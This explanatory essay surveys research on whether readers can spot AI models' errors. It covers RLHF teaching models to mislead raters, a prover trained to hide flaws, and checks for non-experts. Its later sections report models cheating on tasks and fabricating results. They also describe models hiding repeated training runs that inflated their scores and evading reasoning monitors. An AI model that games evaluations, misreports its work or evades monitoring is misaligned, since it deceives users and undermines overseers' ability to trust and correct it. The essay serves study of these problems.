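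## Do better models make errors easier to spot?

Newer models make fewer mistakes than the ones Hsu, Schwartz and Brooks used, but the mistakes that remain may be easier or harder for a reader to notice. If a share *e* of a model's explanations is wrong and she accepts a share *w* of those, the share that is both wrong and accepted is *e* × *w*. If a new model errs half as often but she misses its errors twice as often, she misses as many errors as before.

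Most benchmarks count right answers, so they measure only *e*. A few studies have also looked at *w*, and some suggest that the methods developers use to improve models can make errors harder to spot.

### Training on human approval

After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further on people's judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their ratings. The developers then train the original model to produce answers with higher predicted ratings.

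*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) explains how training on human approval can go wrong. Developers want correct answers, but checking answers takes experts and time, so they train on approval predicted by a reward model instead. People in a hurry approve of some answers that only look right, and the reward model learns to do the same.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that raters approve 80% of right answers, 40% of plainly argued wrong answers, and 70% of wrong answers that cite an impressive statistic. If a model is right half the time and argues plainly, raters approve 60% of its answers. If it starts adding impressive statistics to its wrong answers, approval rises to 75%, although it is right no more often. To reach 75% by being right more often, it would have to answer 87.5% of questions correctly. When questions are hard for both the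 model and the raters, the model may therefore learn to add statistics before it learns to be right more often, even if no developer intends this.

Wen and colleagues tested whether such training misleads people. In a reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five freelancers hired through Upwork could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In a programming task, ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task and compared people's judgements of the model's output from before and after training. They trained the reading model twice, once with a reward model built for the task and once with a general one built from users' preferences between chatbots.

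| Task | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | Judgements that were mistaken, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the models' accuracy barely changed. The reading model made up evidence both before and after training, but after training people found the made-up evidence more convincing, and the model contradicted itself less often. In the programming task, the model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because students in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests. The trained model wrote programs that were harder to read and often passed the students' tests while failing others. One program passed every test an evaluator tried but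 only 26.8% of the full set.

The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so carelessness doesn't explain these results. The choice of reward mattered more. In a smaller comparison, people accepted wrong answers far less often when the model had been rewarded for being correct than when it had been rewarded for winning approval.

### A failed replication

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found a serious flaw in the reading experiment when they tried to build on it, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The training code cut the stories so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was never given the stories at all, so it could not learn which answers were right and could reward little except persuasive arguments.

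Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward model after restoring the stories, switching to a newer model and having it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50%. They did not repeat the human evaluations or rerun the other two versions. The missing stories may not be the whole explanation. When they put the shortened stories back but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the predicted ratings rose.

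They accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, but think the original experiment exaggerated its effect. Wen's team replied that they withheld information deliberately, since real raters often can't check a long source, but they don't mention this in their paper. If so, the two results are compatible. Training made the arguments more persuasive when the reward model couldn't check the answers, and made the answers more accurate when it could. A user who gives a thumbs-up to an explanation in an unfamiliar field is in a position closer to that of the reward model that never saw the story.

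*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar side effect of approval training. RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%. On one set of test questions, it also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements. These four measures describe the model's language, not how many errors readers missed.

### Fewer refusals and more wrong answers

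A model's failures can also become less visible when it starts answering questions it used to avoid. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) collected about 4.2 million answers from 32 models in the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. The questions covered addition, anagrams, geography, science and practical jobs such as rearranging a schedule, with 15 different wordings for each kind of task. They classified each answer as correct, incorrect or avoidant. Avoidant answers included refusals, evasions and text that didn't address the question.

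Larger models, and models trained to follow instructions, got more answers right. The instruction-trained models also avoided far fewer questions, but many of the answers they gave instead were wrong. GPT-4 almost never avoided a question. Models also didn't reliably avoid harder questions more often than easier ones. A plausible wrong answer is harder to notice than a refusal, which plainly leaves the question unanswered.

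In a second study, people recruited online, mostly non-experts, judged whether models' answers were correct. They rarely accepted wrong answers to easy addition problems and many anagrams, which are simple to check. On the other tasks, they were unreliable at catching errors at almost every level of difficulty. According to Futurism, participants misjudged between 10% and 40% of the answers.

As models shifted from avoiding questions to answering them wrongly, visible failures gave way to less visible ones, but this does not show that a larger model's error is harder to notice than the same error from a smaller model. Zhou and colleagues also studied only models from 2020 to 2023 and left out systems that reason at length or use outside tools.

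*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* suggests that models guess because benchmark scoring rewards it. If a benchmark counts only correct answers, "I don't know" scores zero, while a random guess among four options has a 25% chance of earning a point. Deducting a third of a point for each wrong answer would remove that advantage, because the average gain from guessing would then be 0.25 − 0.75/3 = 0.

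### A measure of visibility

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a direct measure of how visible errors are. The measure, *error verifiability*, is how well a justification lets a rater judge whether the answer is correct. Raters judge each answer once on its own and once with its justification. The researchers sort the answers into four groups by whether the answer is right and whether the rater judged it correctly without the justification. The score is how often raters judge correctly with the justification, averaged equally across the four groups.

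| Answer | Judgement without the justification | What a good justification does | Score if the rater accepts everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Correct | Leaves the judgement alone | 1 |
| Right | Mistaken | Shows that the answer is right | 1 |
| Wrong | Correct | Leaves the judgement alone | 0 |
| Wrong | Mistaken | Exposes the error | 0 |

A rater who accepts everything scores (1 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.5, the same as a coin toss, however often the model is right. The score is closely related to discrimination, which is the acceptance rate for right answers minus the acceptance rate for wrong ones. If easy and hard cases count equally, a score of 0.5 means a discrimination of zero, and a score of 0.8 means 60 percentage points.

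Zhu and colleagues used three inexpensive models as raters: GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. They sampled 200 questions from each of five benchmarks in mathematics and factual knowledge.

### Verifiability as accuracy rises

The researchers first followed two small models, Tulu3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B, through four stages of training. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Tulu's accuracy rose from 32.4% to 88.2%. Zhu and colleagues conclude that verifiability changed little by comparison, but fell on these problems when the developers trained the models on preferences between pairs of answers. Before that stage, Tulu's justifications let raters catch 71.7% of the errors they had missed when they saw only the answer, compared with 60.2% afterwards. The researchers suggest that preference training makes all answers more fluent and so removes signs that some are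 wrong.

The detailed results are more favourable to training than this summary. Between the first stage and the last, both models' overall scores rose on all four benchmarks reported, by 5 to 13 points on a 100-point scale, mostly because raters became much better at confirming right answers. Errors that raters had caught without a justification became harder to catch in all eight comparisons, but errors they had missed without one became easier to catch in six. During the preference stage, however, 14 of the 16 detection rates for wrong answers fell, mostly by two to seven points.

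The researchers also compared seven models of different sizes, and the most accurate ones tended to have the lowest verifiability. On GSM8K, OLMo2-7B was right 75.4% of the time and scored 0.760 for verifiability, while DeepSeek-V3 was right 95.9% of the time and scored 0.569. When raters saw DeepSeek's justifications, they caught only 7.3% of the errors they had missed when they saw the answer alone, and 26.3% of the errors they had caught that way. Llama 4 Maverick was an exception. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, it was right 90.3% of the time and had the highest verifiability of the seven, at 0.833.

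The models in these comparisons make different errors. A better model no longer makes the easy mistakes, so its remaining errors may be harder to notice however it explains them. There are also few errors to study, since an error rate of 4.1% on 200 questions means about eight answers marked wrong. If the answer key is faulty for even one or two of those, raters may be counted as missing an error when they accepted a correct answer.

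### Models in place of readers

Almost all of the judgements came from models, so the results apply to human readers only if people judge similarly. To check this, Zhu and colleagues recruited 19 undergraduates who had passed a test of mathematics and English. Each student judged eight answers without justifications and eight with them, all to MATH500 problems. The students were right 83.6% of the time without justifications and 80.9% with them. The difference is about four judgements out of roughly 150, which is too small to show that justifications did harm, but there is no sign that they helped. Many of the students could probably work out the answers themselves. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people who already knew the solution also gained nothing from explanations.

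Agreement between models and students was about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Zhu and colleagues call this high, but it leaves room for many differences. They did not measure agreement on factual questions, where people are less able to reason their way to the answer.

Another difficulty is that the model raters could write out a short piece of reasoning before deciding when they weren't shown the justification, but had to answer yes or no at once when they were. The researchers chose this combination because it matched the students' judgements best. But if a rater caught an error without the justification and missed it with the justification, the cause may have been that it couldn't write out its reasoning, rather than that the justification misled it.

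Model raters may also make the same mistakes as the models they judge. In *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*, models from different families scored close to the maximum but gave identical wrong answers to the hardest questions. A rater that makes the same mistake will accept the wrong answer whatever the justification contains. Model ratings could therefore make the best models' errors seem harder to spot than they would be for a knowledgeable person.

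*Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) tested whether raters agree about why an answer is wrong. It compared models' judgements with those of native speakers of eleven languages, who reviewed 179 reasoning traces. As its title indicates, raters could agree that an answer was wrong but disagree about how the reasoning had failed. Zhu and colleagues' score can't detect this disagreement, because it records only the verdict on the answer.

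### Changing the wording or adding information

Zhu and colleagues also had a model rewrite the justifications, keeping the answers the same, by breaking the text into numbered steps, making it more formal, or shortening it. On GSM8K, all three changes lowered verifiability for all three models tested, by up to 8 points. On the other benchmarks, the effects were small and inconsistent.

Adding expressions of doubt hardly helped. The researchers ranked each model's answers by its confidence and rewrote the least confident ones to sound uncertain. If low confidence had been a good sign of error, verifiability should have peaked when only some of the answers sounded uncertain. In most cases, it was highest when all or none of them did, and the gain was usually below 2 points.

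*LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026) reports a partly contrary result for models that labelled what people said in classrooms and gave a reason for each label. Correct labels tended to come with short, definite reasons tied to the speaker's words, while wrong ones came with more hedging and padding. Unprompted hedging may therefore carry information that hedging added on request does not. But wrong reasons were often fluent and complex, and the paper warns that they come to resemble right ones as models write better.

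Two other kinds of rewriting did raise verifiability, and both added new information. For mathematics, a model compared the answer with several alternative answers to the same question, then rewrote the justification to point out the disagreements. This raised the score by 2 to 8 points for every model. With Tulu on GSM8K, raters caught 60.6% of the errors they had missed from the answer alone, up from 42.4%.

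This comparison did not work reliably for factual questions. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it lowered Tulu's score by 7 points. Comparing answers can expose a calculation error when the results disagree, but several answers may repeat the same false fact. For factual questions, the researchers instead had Claude Sonnet 4.5 check each claim and put a visible note beside any that was wrong or that it could not verify. Scores rose by 3 to 9 points. Claude was much stronger than the small models it was checking, so the gain shows that a better-informed checker helps, but not that a leading model could expose its own errors in the same way.

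### When errors become rare

A better model can leave a reader with fewer undetected errors even if each error becomes harder to spot. Suppose a reader reads 100 explanations from an older model and 100 from a newer one, with these invented error rates.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong explanations | 20 | 4 |
| Share of errors she misses | 40% | 90% |
| Errors she catches | 12 | 0.4 |
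| Errors she accepts | 8 | 3.6 |

If she accepts all the right explanations, her discrimination falls from 60 points to 10. But false trust, the share of accepted explanations that are wrong, also falls from 9.1% to 3.6%. The newer model serves her better even though she can rarely spot its mistakes. The harm from less visible errors is also limited. She already misses 40% of the older model's errors, so any model that errs less than 40% as often is an improvement, even if she catches none of its errors.

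Zhu and colleagues' figures allow a rough check on whether this has happened. The paper reports how often raters missed errors in each group but not the groups' sizes, so multiplying these rates by the error rate gives a range. MMLU is a benchmark of academic questions in many subjects.

| Benchmark and model | Answers wrong | Wrong answers accepted | Undetected errors per 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
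| GSM8K, OLMo2-7B | 24.6% | 28–53% | 7–13 |
| GSM8K, DeepSeek-V3 | 4.1% | 74–93% | 3–4 |
| MMLU, OLMo2-7B | 43.7% | 16–52% | 7–23 |
| MMLU, Grok-4 | 28.4% | 80–93% | 23–26 |

The stronger model left fewer undetected errors on the school problems, because its error rate was so much lower, but not on the academic questions. Grok-4's result may be misleading, however, because the grading program marked an answer wrong whenever it could not find a letter for the chosen option. Some of Grok-4's supposed errors may have been correct answers in an unexpected format, which the raters were right to accept.

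Overall accuracy can also improve while a particular kind of error becomes more common. According to Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek overgeneralised more than older models when they summarised research. Turning a finding about some patients into one about all patients is another example of leaving out a condition.

The benefit of rarer errors also depends on how many questions the reader then trusts the model with, and how hard they are. In the invented example, she catches an error about once in every 8 explanations from the older model and once in every 250 from the newer one. Judging from her own experience, the newer model would seem to be almost never wrong, although it is wrong once in 25 explanations. If she trusts it with more than about 2.2 times as many questions, she will accept more errors in total than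 she did with the older one. She may also move on to harder questions, where the error rate is higher.

Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) raises the related concern that people may stop checking facts altogether once AI is accurate often enough. The harm would depend on the kind of check they gave up. In the example, reading the newer model's explanations critically catches only 0.4 errors per 100, so stopping would change little. Suppose instead that she uses a test that catches half of the errors however well the explanation is written, as making two simultaneous purchases might for the booking program. She would then catch about 2 of the 4 errors, and without the test she would accept roughly twice as many.

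## What can a model do to expose its own errors?

In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, rewriting a justification helped mainly when it added information. A model can also add information about its own work by including a confidence estimate, linking to its sources, arguing in steps that a weaker checker can follow, and listing what it left undone.

### Stating confidence

A model's internal probabilities are a fair guide to which of its answers are right, but little of that information reaches the reader. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much is lost, using 301 people and three models, GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o. For multiple-choice questions, they defined the model's confidence as the probability it gave its chosen option. For trivia questions, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used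 the probability it gave to "true". In the first experiment, people saw each question with the model's ordinary explanation, but not its confidence, and estimated the chance that the answer was correct.

In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the models' own confidence was higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. People's confidence was higher for the right answer only 59% or 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On the multiple-choice questions, people also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy.

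In a second experiment, the researchers had the models write explanations that sounded sure, somewhat sure or unsure, with long reasons, short reasons or none. People were more confident in an answer when the explanation sounded surer or was longer, although the extra text did not help them tell right from wrong. Given a right and a wrong answer with long explanations, they were more confident in the right one 54% of the time, compared with 57% when they read only the answer and how sure the model was.

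In this experiment, the wording was unrelated to the model's actual confidence. To estimate the effect of honest wording, Steyvers and colleagues selected the judgements in which the two happened to match, such as those where the wording was unsure and the model had given its answer a low probability. In these cases, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their *calibration* also improved: their confidence was closer to how often the answers were right. But their own answers were no more accurate, probably because most of them didn't know enough to replace a wrong answer with a right one. Across the multiple-choice experiments, when people chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

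This was a simulation based on recorded judgements, and nobody in it used a model that always matched its wording to its confidence. When Zhu and colleagues added hedges to low-confidence answers, their raters hardly benefited. A model can also be confident and wrong. If it gives its answer about Repeatable Read the same high probability whichever database is in use, reporting its confidence accurately would only reassure the engineer with the booking program.

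A model that is unsure can also decline to answer. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. The firm calculates the share of questions a model failed to answer correctly on which the model guessed instead of admitting that it did not know. It reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026), it reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

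These rates leave out the questions a model gets right, so they don't show what share of its answers are wrong. Suppose one model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 59% of the other 30. About 18 of its answers are wrong, or 20% of the total it gives. A second model answers only 40 correctly and guesses wrongly on 4% of the other 60. Only about 6% of its answers are wrong, but it leaves about 58 questions unanswered. If the first model answered 95 questions correctly and still guessed wrongly on 59% of the rest, only 3% of its answers would be wrong.

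### Showing sources and contradictions

A link to a source gives the reader something to check outside the explanation. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues tested whether links help. They asked 308 American adults eight obscure factual questions each, all of which fewer than half of people in a pilot study had answered correctly. Participants saw one reply per question from a fictional model called Theta, which was right half the time. Some replies contained only an answer, while others added an explanation, three links to sources, or both.

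| What the reply added | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 points |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 points |

The figures are negative because of the choice of questions, for which the wrong answers often sounded more plausible than the right ones. Explanations led people to accept more answers, both right and wrong, while sources alone led them to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

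Sources without an explanation were best at exposing errors, but they are not always the better choice. With Theta right half the time, people reached the right answer 52.6% of the time with sources alone and 51.5% with sources and an explanation. If people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates from a model that was right 90% of the time, the figures would be about 69% and 74%. At those rates, adding the explanation helps once the model is right more than about 57% of the time, because it then leads people to accept more additional right answers than additional errors.

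Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked a link to a source. When people did open one, they spent about twice as long on the question and rejected 37.0% of Theta's wrong answers, compared with 24.2% when they had links but ignored them. Since participants chose whether to click, the difference may partly be that those who did were already more careful. Even they accepted most of the wrong answers. Kim and colleagues had also confirmed that the sources were real and relevant, which users can't count on with other links.

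Citing sources may be especially useful for exposing errors where the model wrongly applies a result from a similar case. If the model had linked to PostgreSQL's manual, the engineer could have noticed that the page described a different database from hers, even without understanding snapshots.

Kim and colleagues also looked at contradictions within explanations. In one reply, the model stated that more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts Brazil's share at about half. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. People accepted those answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. The researchers had not planted the contradictions, so the three questions may have differed from the others in other ways. None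 of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment can't show whether people would reject a right answer because of one.

The researchers suggest having software detect and highlight contradictions. This could help a newcomer, who can see that two figures conflict without knowing which is correct. But she would get fewer warnings from a model that had learned to be consistent without becoming more accurate, like the one Wen and colleagues trained on human approval.

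Another approach is to show which parts of a source affected the model's answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis from the University of Copenhagen, compares highlighted words, written reasons and step-by-step reasoning. Sun judges them by whether they reflect how the model reached its answer, whether people find them understandable, and whether they help people achieve their goals. An explanation can be readable and persuasive and still misrepresent how the model decided. Sun argues that no single form is enough for every task.

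In one of Sun's examples, a model checks a claim about someone named Rodney against a passage of evidence. Highlighting "Rodney", "California" and "USA" shows which words mattered, but not that the model matched the name in the claim to the name in the evidence. Highlighting such pairs would let a reader check whether, for example, the two names refer to the same person. The highlights would still show only what influenced the model, and the evidence itself could be wrong.

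### Arguments that a weaker checker can follow

Developers can also train a model to write solutions that are easy to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) call this property legibility in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. Working at OpenAI, they first trained a model only to get the right answers to grade-school mathematics problems. Its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge each solution, became slower and less accurate.

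To prevent this, the researchers set up a game between two models. A *prover* writes solutions, and a much smaller *verifier* scores them. Let *h*(*x*) be a helpful prover's solution to problem *x*, let *s*(*x*) be a solution from any prover of the same kind, including one that tries to deceive, and let *v* be the verifier's score, from 0 to 1. In the ideal case,

*h*(*x*) is correct and *v*(*x*, *h*(*x*)) = 1 for every problem, and *v*(*x*, *s*(*x*)) = 0 whenever *s*(*x*) is wrong.

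The first condition is called completeness and the second soundness. Real models meet neither perfectly, so the researchers tried to get closer to both over several rounds of training:

1. They train the verifier on solutions to problems with known answers, so that it learns to score right solutions above wrong ones.
2. They train the prover in two roles. In the helpful role, it earns a reward for right solutions that the verifier finds convincing. In the "sneaky" role, it earns a reward for wrong solutions that the verifier finds convincing.
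3. They add the prover's new solutions to the verifier's training material, then start again from the original versions of both models.

In each round, the verifier therefore learns from mistakes that fooled its predecessor, and the helpful prover has to write solutions that can be told apart from clever fakes. In later rounds, the verifiers were harder to fool, the helpful prover solved more problems, and contractors judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, contractors could judge its solutions about as well as the original model's, though the original model had solved far fewer problems.

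The contractors played no part in the training, so a style that suited a small model also suited people in a hurry. The method worked when the verifier was trained with about a thousandth of the prover's computing power, but became unstable at a ten-thousandth. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a verifier can be too weak to check a solution at all. A newcomer to a field may also be unable to check one, especially if the error is a missing condition and every written step is sound.

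This kind of training also produces a model that is good at hiding errors. The sneaky prover's early solutions contained obvious mistakes, but its later ones often had a single flaw, such as translating the words of a problem into the wrong equation. Contractors caught fewer of the prover's errors over time, although this result comes from a pilot study the researchers consider flawed.

The other drawback is lower accuracy. Kim and Lee (2026) report in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* that the prover trained in the game solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for the model trained only to be right. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. At those rates, the easier-to-check model makes twice as many errors, so a reader accepts fewer errors overall only if the share she misses is less than half what it would be with the other model.

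Kim and Lee tried to avoid the loss of accuracy by dividing the work between two models. They first trained a solver to get right answers, then a translator to rewrite its solutions so that a small verifier could check them. The translator had to keep the solver's answer, and did so 99.8% of the time on new problems. On a test of 1,024 problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions were right 56.9% of the time, compared with 22.3% for a model trained in a game like Kirchner's.

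The translator preserves accuracy almost by design, since its task is to repeat the solver's answer. Kim and Lee observed that the translations became shorter and better organised, but did not test whether people found them easier to check. They also note that their version of the original game gave the model no chance to reason before writing its proof, which may explain much of its poor score.

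When the solver is wrong, the translator has to present an answer it didn't choose, much like the model that wrote one-sided explanations for Palod and colleagues. Kim and Lee's reward partly allows for this by taking points from a translation of a wrong answer if it is unusually convincing. But a translation that scores below average with the verifier loses even more points, so the translator has only a weak incentive to make a wrong answer less convincing.

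### Reporting what was left undone

A model can help a reader most directly by telling her what it assumed or failed to do. "I assumed you were using PostgreSQL and did not check" would have alerted the engineer to the mistake without her having to learn anything about databases. Such a statement is useful even when the model is confident.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that, in two tests, both new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. On most other alignment tests, the models did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra. The models' system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), adds that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated. If it reports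 obstacles more carefully when it recognises a test, the results will understate how much it leaves out in ordinary use.

OpenAI had already held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it sometimes misreported which actions it had and had not taken, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short in how it communicated its actions, among other things.

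*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), published by the research group Epoch AI, gives a detailed example of what such omissions can hide. In the experiment it describes, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time to invent a new way of training AI models. The researchers compared the results with a recent human-devised method that neither model had seen. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after the researchers accounted for its slower training and excluded gains from repeated runs.

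Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which can make a useless method look good by chance. If the scores from ten runs of the same method follow a bell curve, the best will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the method's true performance. Readers can allow for this only if they know how many runs there were. Fable 5 mentioned its reruns only in passing and for some of the measures, and Sol did not mention its reruns at all. The models' transcripts show that both had recognised that the reruns would falsely inflate their scores. Fable 5's transcript described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model being trained).

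The write-ups also described the new methods at length without making clear that these methods had little effect or resembled existing work. A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, scored higher by partly rebuilding the human researchers' method, which it had probably seen in training. It did not disclose this, although it had searched the code it was given for the method's abbreviation. Owen and Bye point out that these write-ups were not directly untrue. Someone checking them sentence by sentence might therefore have found little wrong.

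The researchers could find the omissions because they had the transcripts and the records of the runs. Users seldom get full transcripts, and a model's reasoning may also become less reliable for finding omissions. According to the system card that Mowshowitz quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests.

Invented results are a more serious problem than omitted ones. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged cases of GPT-5.6 "cheating on tasks and fabricating research results". The independent evaluator METR tried to estimate the length of software tasks the model could complete half the time, measured by how long they would take a person. The estimate was about 11 hours if attempts at cheating counted as failures, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. An evaluator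 that failed to notice the cheating would have reported the higher figure. METR did not consider either figure a robust measurement.

### Developers' rules and their models' behaviour

Anthropic and OpenAI have both written rules that cover much of this behaviour. In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic asks its Claude models to acknowledge uncertainty and to convey neither more nor less confidence than they have. It also expects them to be honest, as a conscientious professional would be, about what they did and did not do and about any mistakes. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec rank outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

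OpenAI's ranking is more specific, but it doesn't settle when a model should guess. If a model is 70% sure of an answer, giving it could lead to the best outcome or the worst, and the ranking doesn't specify how much worse a confident error is than not answering. Under Anthropic's rule, the model would decide whether to answer but make its doubt plain. Neither document shows how models behave in practice, but the guessing rates for GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 suggest that both often give a wrong answer when the user would have been better off with none.

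Both documents also cover omissions. OpenAI's definition of lying includes deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding. Anthropic's definition of deception includes intentionally creating a false impression through technically true statements or selective framing. A write-up that reports only the best of several runs seems to break both rules, and both Sol and Fable 5 produced one. But both rules depend on intent, and Owen and Bye could not tell to what extent the models were cheating intentionally, were confused or were behaving incoherently. Such a write-up misleads readers whatever the cause, so a developer that wants to protect them has to measure what its models leave out.

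## What can a reader check without knowing the field?

Readers can catch some of a model's mistakes themselves, using checks that require little or no knowledge of the field. Each check finds only certain kinds of error.

Suppose a language teacher with no training in statistics tests her class before and after a course. She wants to know whether the improvement is larger than the ordinary ups and downs of test scores, and for that she needs the variance of the difference between the two scores. Variance measures how spread out a set of numbers is. It is the average squared distance from the mean, so if every score is 2 points from the mean, the variance is 4. A model tells her that, for two independent quantities, the variance of the difference is the difference of the variances:

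Var(*X* − *Y*) = Var(*X*) − Var(*Y*).

"Independent" means that knowing one quantity gives no information about the other. The rule is wrong for variances, but it looks natural because it does hold for averages.

### Units and orders of magnitude

A reader can check any physical equation by looking up the units and seeing whether they match on both sides, as they must if the equation is correct. *Sensemaking of physics equations* (Hofmann, Klein and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the upward force on an object in water, which is the water's density times gravitational acceleration times the volume displaced. Multiplying kg/m³ by m/s² and m³ gives kg·m/s², the unit of force. If an explanation left out the volume, the units would no longer match.

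But the check cannot detect a wrong number or a wrong sign. Hofmann and colleagues note that the formula for a pendulum's period, 2π√(*l*/*g*), would pass with any other number in place of 2π. The teacher's formula passes too. Her scores are in points, so the variances are in points squared, and so is the result whether she adds or subtracts them. Checking the units would help only if the model had confused the variance with the standard deviation, which is in points.

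She can also ask whether a result is roughly the right size. In another of their examples, a formula for the strength of sunlight at the Earth's distance gives about 1,400 watts per square metre, close to the power of a toaster, which is believable. This check catches errors of a factor of ten or more, such as kilometres entered as metres. But it requires a trusted value to compare against, and newcomers to a field have few of those. If the teacher's two variances were 5 and 4, the model's rule would give 1 instead of 9, the right answer for independent scores, and a variance of 1 would not look odd to her.

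### Extreme and special cases

*Blending physical knowledge with mathematical form in physics problem solving* (2018) describes how physics students test a formula they have derived. They imagine one quantity becoming very large, very small or equal to some special value, and work out from the physical situation what should happen. Then they check whether the formula gives the same result.

The teacher could test the model's rule using only the definition of variance. Suppose she picks one pupil at random from each of two classes with equally spread scores and compares their scores. The rule gives the gap a variance of zero, so the gap would have to be the same for every pair of pupils. That can't be true when scores vary within each class. If the second class had more varied scores, the rule would give a negative variance, which is impossible because variance is an average of squares.

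She does have to choose the case well. If everyone in the second class had the same score, its variance would be zero, and the model's rule and the right formula would both give the variance of the first class, so checking this case would not expose the error. Hofmann and colleagues report that learners often pick uninformative cases. For an object sliding down a slope, an angle of 27° gives a number that nobody can judge without measuring, whereas 90° should give free fall. The 31 physicists they surveyed at one university thought students find limiting cases harder than unit checks. Some of Schwartz's cross-checks on Claude's calculation were also uninformative.

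Testing a formula on a special case can show that it is wrong, but passing the test doesn't prove it right. The test may also give no hint of the correct formula.

### A small example by hand

Working through a small example can supply that hint. Two dice have 36 equally likely outcomes. The difference between them is 0 in six outcomes, 1 in ten, 2 in eight, 3 in six, 4 in four and 5 in two, ignoring the sign. The average difference is zero, so the variance is the average of the squares:

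(10 × 1 + 8 × 4 + 6 × 9 + 4 × 16 + 2 × 25) / 36 = 210/36 ≈ 5.83.

A single die has a variance of about 2.92. The model's rule gives 0 for two dice, while adding the variances gives 5.83, so the teacher can guess that the minus sign should be a plus.

One example can fit several rules, though. The rule "twice the larger variance" would also give 5.83. To rule it out, she could replace one die with a coin, counted as 0 or 1, which has a variance of 0.25. Listing the 12 outcomes gives a variance of about 3.17, which is the sum of the two variances, not twice the larger one.

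Working through a small example takes only arithmetic and a definition, and it catches many faulty derivations. It can also expose a missing condition if the example breaks that condition. For instance, trying binary search on a short unsorted list can reveal that the method works only on sorted lists. The check misses any condition that the example meets. Rolls of two dice are independent, so an example that uses them can't show whether a result holds for quantities that depend on each other.

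### Running a simulation or the code

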